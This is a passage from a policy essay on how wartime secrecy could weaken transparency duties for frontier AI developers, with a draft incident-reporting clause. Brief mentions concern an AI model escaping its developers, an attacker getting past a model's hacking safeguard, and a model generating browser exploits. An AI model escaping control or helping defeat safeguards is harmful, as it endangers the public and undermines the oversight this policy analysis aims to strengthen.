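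When an order lasted more than three years, the older patents received 41% fewer citations from later American inventions while it was in force. The loss was 45% when the count included the five years after publication, so inventors did not catch up once they could read the patents. Another statistical method gave smaller losses of 29% and 33%. Orders of less than a year had no measurable effect, as expected if secrecy caused the losses, because patents in that period stayed unpublished until the office granted them and such short orders did not delay publication. But the study covers only orders that officials eventually lifted, so it provides no evidence about the inventions they considered most dangerous.

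Neither study measured a foreign rival's progress. They show that other people often fail to reinvent a secret quickly, which supports the case for secrecy, since what slowed American inventors would probably have slowed foreign ones too. But officials can't limit the effect to the enemy. In AI, the outsiders who lost access would include academics and small companies working to make models safer.

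### How far behind rivals are in late 2026

Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that most Chinese developers publish their weights. The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore a fair guide to how far behind China is, though an imperfect one, because a Chinese developer may have a better model that it has not released.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days earlier a closed model reached an open model's current score. On December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, from the American company Amazon, was 177. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Barry put GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese developer Z.ai, six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, using different tests, the UK's AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months, and six to ten months for earlier open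 models.

These gaps may look shorter than they are because developers can train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 sets of tests and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

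Rivals also seem to be catching up faster when a new kind of model appears. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that "nothing stays secret forever", found that open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model trained to reason at length, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the current period of reliable agents.

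### What the gaps say about how long a secret lasts

The time a method stays secret can be longer than a three-month gap between models. Developers know their methods well before release; GPT-4, for example, finished training 218 days before the public could use it. A rival can also match a model's score with a different method and still lack the original one, which might improve its model further.

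Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways a rival can keep up: inventing its own methods, copying the leader's, or training on the answers that the leader's model gives. The last probably helps a poorer rival most, by letting it reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. Secrecy about safety findings would do almost nothing to stop this. Restricting who can use the model would help stop it, but would also shut out ordinary customers and independent testers.

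A rival can copy a system with very little published information. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Just knowing that something is possible can persuade a rival to pursue it.

The effect that keeping methods secret could have on a rival depends partly on how much methods matter compared with chips. Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete, and notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in models' abilities.

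Both can be right, because better algorithms can produce most of the progress without giving anyone much of a lead if rivals soon match them. That seems to be roughly what has happened, since developers with far fewer chips are only months behind. It also fits Scher's evidence that researchers can develop many innovations with few chips.

Aschenbrenner's 24 months ended in June 2026. He had expected American developers to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and they are months ahead. Theft may be part of the reason, as he predicted, but rivals may also have invented methods independently or trained on answers from the leaders' models. We can't tell from the gaps alone how much each contributed. Stricter wartime secrecy might preserve a longer lead, especially if the public lost access to the best models.

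The jump in models' hacking skills between AISI's April and December tests suggests that a lead of a few months could still matter a great deal in a war. A government could therefore have good reason to keep a new method secret for six months. It would have much less reason to keep it secret for the several years that a wartime patent secrecy order could last, because for most of that time the enemy might already have the method or no longer need it.

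### Which information is worth keeping secret

The table sorts five kinds of information by what they would give a rival and what they would give the public. The last column is a judgment based on the evidence above, not a statement of current law.

| Information | Value to a rival | Value to public safety | What the evidence favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high, because the rival gets a working model and can remove its safeguards | Low for most people, though researchers can learn from them | Secrecy until models that anyone can download are about as capable |
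| Training methods | High, usually for months | Usually low, but high for methods that make models safer | Ordinary commercial secrecy, with legal bans only for specific methods and short periods |
| Capability scores | Some before release, little afterwards | High | Publication, without the test questions |
| Unpatched software flaws | Very high, because an attacker can use one the same day | High for whoever can repair the flaw | Secrecy until users have the repair |
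| Incident facts | Low, apart from the exact technique | High | Publication, with the technique held back until the developer has fixed the problem |

The case for protection is clearest for model weights. A thief would save months of work and the cost of training, and the public can learn what a model does without having its weights. Secrecy limits what researchers can study, but a developer can give them supervised access. Protection matters more if a model can greatly speed up AI research, because even brief access could help a rival advance.

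Training methods are the hardest case. The graphite story supports secrecy, and the patent studies suggest that outsiders do not quickly replace what they can't read. But the same studies also show how much useful work secrecy prevents at home. Since developers already guard their best methods, a ban on publishing them would mostly silence academics and the few companies that want to publish. A ban would be especially harmful if it covered methods for detecting deception or keeping a model under control. If a Chinese model escaped its developers, Americans could be among the victims, so the United States benefits when its rivals use these methods too.

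A capability score reveals little once a model is on sale, because a rival can buy access and run its own tests. The score of an unreleased model is more sensitive, because a rival can learn from it what is possible and a thief can learn which developer to steal from. But outsiders can't check unreleased models for themselves, which is why Kokotajlo wants their scores published. A developer could reasonably compromise by announcing that an internal model had passed a stated danger level, without publishing detailed results or training methods.

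For software flaws, the evidence for temporary secrecy has become stronger. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its research, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 worked backwards from repairs to the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Even publishing a repair can therefore reveal the flaw before users are protected.

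Facts about incidents help a rival least. The date of a failure, the harm it did and how long a safeguard was down would not help anyone train a better model. If these facts are secret, a hospital that has never heard of the failure will go on using the model. Officials might object that an enemy could learn from an incident report that American hospitals depend on an unreliable system, but if the model is on sale, the enemy can look for its weaknesses directly.

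## How to write transparency duties that hold in wartime

Legislators can keep model weights and unrepaired software flaws secret, but they also need a rule that keeps the rest public. To hold against a wartime government, that rule must be in a federal statute. States can limit what developers choose to withhold, but only Congress can limit what federal officials order them to withhold.

The closest existing template is a review of Anthropic that an outside group published in November 2026. Anthropic controlled what the reviewers could publish, and most of the drafter's choices concern problems caused by that control.

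### What METR's review of Anthropic let the public check

Staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

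Under the terms set out at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could "accelerate other AI developers".

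| What an outsider might want to check | Was it possible? |
|---|---|
| Whether Anthropic removed evidence that mattered | Yes, because METR could disclose this |
| The estimate from test scores, 1.9 times the earlier rate | Partly, because nobody outside can retest the unreleased models behind it |
| What might slow the acceleration down | No, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks |
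| Whether each redaction was necessary | No |
| Whether Anthropic's public risk report matched its private one | Only through METR, which had read both |

The last check found a substantive difference between the public and private versions. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, which added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Publishing that sentence would hardly have helped a competitor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

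A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued in September that METR was too close to Anthropic and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR's willingness to publish an awkward conclusion counts against the first charge, but the second is correct. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that under earlier terms Anthropic could also veto publication, though it made no redactions to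 that earlier review.

### Decide which facts nobody may withhold

A drafter can protect public facts with a general standard or a fixed list. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) proposes a standard under which a developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The paper discussed state bills that were still drafts, but the laws that passed still let developers initially decide what to redact.

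With a standard, nobody has to predict which facts will matter. However, Hattingh's clause would still allow redactions for national security, so in a war a developer could remove the same sentence by citing that reason instead. A fixed list of facts that can't be redacted for any reason would be harder to evade. For an incident, it could include the names of the developer and the model, the dates, the harm, how long a safeguard failed and what users should do.

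The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 shows why the list needs names. Its protection for business secrets did not cover health and safety studies of chemicals. But for decades the Environmental Protection Agency often let companies remove the chemical's name from a study, which made the study almost useless to anyone trying to avoid the chemical. The agency announced in 2010 that it would generally stop allowing this.

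Developers might argue that forced disclosure takes their property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the government publish data on pesticides, and found a taking only where officials had earlier promised secrecy. The Court left the law in place and told Monsanto to seek compensation, although Hattingh writes that it struck down part of the law. Hattingh sensibly advises legislators to set the limit early, before developers can claim that they invested in reliance on secrecy.

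Publishing even a basic fact can be dangerous for a short time, for example when a safeguard is down and attackers can still exploit the gap. The drafter can let a senior official delay publication for a fixed period, but not omit the fact altogether.

### Separate the public summary from the secret annex

Most reports mix facts the public needs with details an attacker could use. Splitting a report into a public summary and a secret annex is better than blacking out lines, because the summary stays readable. But the summary may sound more certain than the annex. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a public paper on Iraq's weapons based on a secret estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public paper left out many of the estimate's caveats and disagreements. The two versions of Anthropic's August report differed in a similar way.

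A drafter can require that the summary give the same conclusion as the annex, with the same level of confidence, and that someone who has read both confirm the match. The summary should also include whatever evidence can safely be made public. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so readers given only a conclusion have to rely on somebody's judgment.

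The drafter also has to specify what the full report must contain, because a rule about redactions doesn't apply to evidence that the developer never included. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes an Anthropic report from February that contained no redactions for METR to comment on but relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

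### Make a named person justify each redaction

Anthropic gave one general reason for all its redactions to METR's assessment. A stricter rule would require a written reason for each redacted passage, signed by a company officer or a federal official. The signature matters because someone can later ask the signer to explain the decision. Intelligence agencies may object to naming their staff, but using a job title and an identification number instead would address most of that concern.

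Chemical regulation offers evidence that this could work. In 2005 Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office reported that the Environmental Protection Agency challenged secrecy claims in only about 14 submissions a year. Companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged. Since 2016, the law has required companies to justify most secrecy claims when they make them.

Someone also needs to see the full text to judge the developer's reasons for redacting it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recommends that developers file a confidential unredacted version with a regulator and that an adjudicator settle disputes. Hattingh would have the state attorney general review the claims, hear the developer's objections and consider other ways to disclose the information before the corrected document is published. This would add work for a small office, so the law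 could require it to review a random sample and every complaint.

### Set an end date

Keeping information secret until the war ends is usually too long, though such a rule is easy to write. A drafter can instead end secrecy after a specific event, such as most users having installed a fix, or set a fixed period for each kind of information. Six months would suit many training methods. Renewal should require a new reason from a more senior official than the one who first approved the secrecy.

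In 1992, Congress set a deadline of October 2017 for making all records on the assassination of President Kennedy fully public, unless the President certified that the harm from release would outweigh the public interest. Most of the collection was released, but Presidents Trump and Biden postponed the rest, and thousands of documents still had redactions in early 2025, more than 60 years after the assassination. A deadline is therefore worth having, but a president who can extend it without limit will probably do so.

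### Give people a way to challenge secrecy

Anyone who asks an agency to declassify a document and is refused can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials. In its first two decades, the panel released more text in well over half of the documents it ruled on. Its members were reviewing their own colleagues' decisions, so this record suggests that agencies classify too much. But appeals often take years, which would be too slow for a warning about a model that hospitals are using.

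A court takes longer to persuade but can enforce a deadline. The FBI uses national security letters to demand customer records from phone and internet companies, and it usually forbids the companies to disclose the demand. Under a 2015 law, a company that objects to the ban can make the government ask a judge within 30 days to approve it. The Ninth Circuit upheld this system in 2017. Few companies use it, probably because they have little to gain from objecting.

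AI developers with federal contracts would have even less reason to object, so the law should also let state attorneys general, affected customers and reporters bring a challenge. The government should have to prove the need for secrecy, and the judge could read the annex in private.

### Choose reviewers who can see everything

Reviewers with security clearances can produce detailed public reports. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, who had access to classified files, publicly reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which a secret court had approved. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, has reviewed secret nuclear weapons plants for decades. It can't order the Energy Department to do anything, but it publishes its recommendations and the department has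 to answer them publicly.

The executive branch can weaken both kinds of reviewer. The Energy Department restricted the safety board's access in 2018, and Congress had to strengthen the board's rights the next year. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later held the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews secret surveillance, in January 2025, leaving it too few members to act.

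In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects to the federal review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409 because the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

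The plan is practical because these centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. They could catch technical mistakes, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and would be poorly placed to accuse their sponsor of hiding something. Publishing the trusted-partner criteria would do more for the public, because a company that officials rejected could see which requirement it had failed.

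Private reviewers also depend on developers for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving METR "employee-like access" and notes that companies that signed a White House accord pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Such access can help a great deal, but a company can withhold it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit a model for British testing.

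GAO is probably the best place for a wartime reviewer. Its staff includes people with security clearances, and the President alone can't dismiss its head. Intelligence agencies have often resisted its requests, so the statute would have to give it an explicit right to AI test results and to the developers' annexes.

### Tell Congress and publish a count

Notice to Congress is useful only if the members who receive it can act on it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was briefed on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not evaluate the program because he was not allowed to consult staff or lawyers. The public learned of it two years later from a newspaper. The same committee did much better investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners, when its staff could study the documents. It published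 a summary of about 500 pages in 2014, though the full report remains secret.

An AI statute should therefore require notice within days to whole committees and their cleared technical staff. Congress can also use its own powers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urges it to subpoena Anthropic for the evidence missing from METR's assessment.

Public counts let outsiders track secret government activity without revealing secrets. Yearly statistics from the Director of National Intelligence showed that the FBI had searched a foreign-intelligence database for information about Americans nearly 3 million times in 2021. The number fell to about 119,000 in 2022, after the FBI changed its rules and systems. The count may not have caused those changes, but it let the public see their effect. For AI, a count should include the number of redacted reports,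 the legal grounds for the redactions, how many were renewed, and the results of any challenges. A single total would not show whether officials were hiding one kind of failure much more often than before.

### What Congress has in front of it

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The same week, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would replace the state laws, with published safety reports, yearly audits and a mandatory government test before release. Khan objects that developers would write the reports and decide what to leave out, while the auditor would check only whether a company had followed its own rules.

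She also warns that Congress could cancel state laws in a day, while the federal testing methods and auditors would take years to build. If a war began during those years, there would be no working duty to report at either the state or federal level. A drafter can prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until an equivalent federal duty is operating.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it when Democrats take control. Supporters could then add rules on secrecy before a war makes the subject harder to discuss.

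### A model clause

These rules could fit into a federal incident-reporting law:

1. Every incident report has a public part that names the developer and model and gives the dates, the harm, how long any safeguard failed and what users should do. Nobody may remove these facts on any ground.
2. If publishing one of these facts would help attackers exploit a continuing failure, the Attorney General may delay it once, in writing, for up to 30 days.
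3. Other sensitive details go into an annex, which the developer files in full with the regulator and GAO. Only cleared staff may read classified parts.
4. For each passage in the annex, a named official or company officer states the legal ground, the expected harm and an end date within 180 days. Only the agency head may renew it, with new reasons.
5. The developer, a state attorney general or any affected person may challenge the secrecy of a passage. It ends after 30 days unless a judge finds that the government or developer has justified it.
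6. GAO reports whether the public part and the annex reach the same conclusion with the same confidence.
7. Every three months the regulator publishes a count of annexes, legal grounds, renewals, challenges and informal government requests for silence. It sends the details to the responsible committees of Congress.

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, a developer learns that someone got past its model's hacking safeguard on February 20 and stole patient records from a hospital. The attacker used an unknown flaw in the hospital's software. The developer repairs the safeguard on March 2 and files its report on March 4.

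The public part names the model and reports that the safeguard failed for ten days, that an attacker stole records from one hospital, and that other hospitals should check their logs for certain signs of intrusion. The annex contains the software flaw, the method used to defeat the safeguard, and a classified NSA test showing the same weakness. All three can stay secret until August 31, unless the agency head renews the secrecy. The reason for hiding the flaw will probably end sooner, once hospitals have installed a repair. If the annex showed that the repaired safeguard still failed in one test out of five, GAO would object to a summary that described the problem as solved.

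### How an unwilling government could defeat it

The easiest way to evade a transparency duty would be to avoid creating a report. Officials could persuade a developer to keep a dangerous model for internal use, or move the testing into a government laboratory. The clause should therefore cover internal models and tests that the government runs. Officials could also telephone a developer and ask it to stay silent. The developer would have to record that request for the quarterly count, but a company that wanted to please the government might not, so employees need a protected way to report the request themselves.

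A government could also follow the wording of the law but defeat its purpose. An agency head could renew every annex at once, giving the same reasons for each, or refuse clearances to lawyers challenging the annexes. The quarterly count would reveal mass renewals but not prevent them. A judge could appoint a lawyer who already had a clearance, but the agency might still argue that the lawyer did not need to see the annex.

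The President might claim that the Constitution gives him final control over classified information, including the facts that the clause makes public. Language in the Supreme Court's *Egan* decision would support him, but the Court did not decide whether a statute could require disclosure, and Congress has regulated nuclear secrets since 1946. In a war, a judge might suspend publication until the courts settled the claim.

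Congress could also repeal the clause or refuse to pay for the reviewers. Cutting the budget would draw less attention because the duty would remain law, with nobody to enforce it. A drafter could make this less effective by funding the reviewers through fees on large developers and letting state attorneys general enforce the public part themselves. Congress could still end either arrangement, but only by passing a law.
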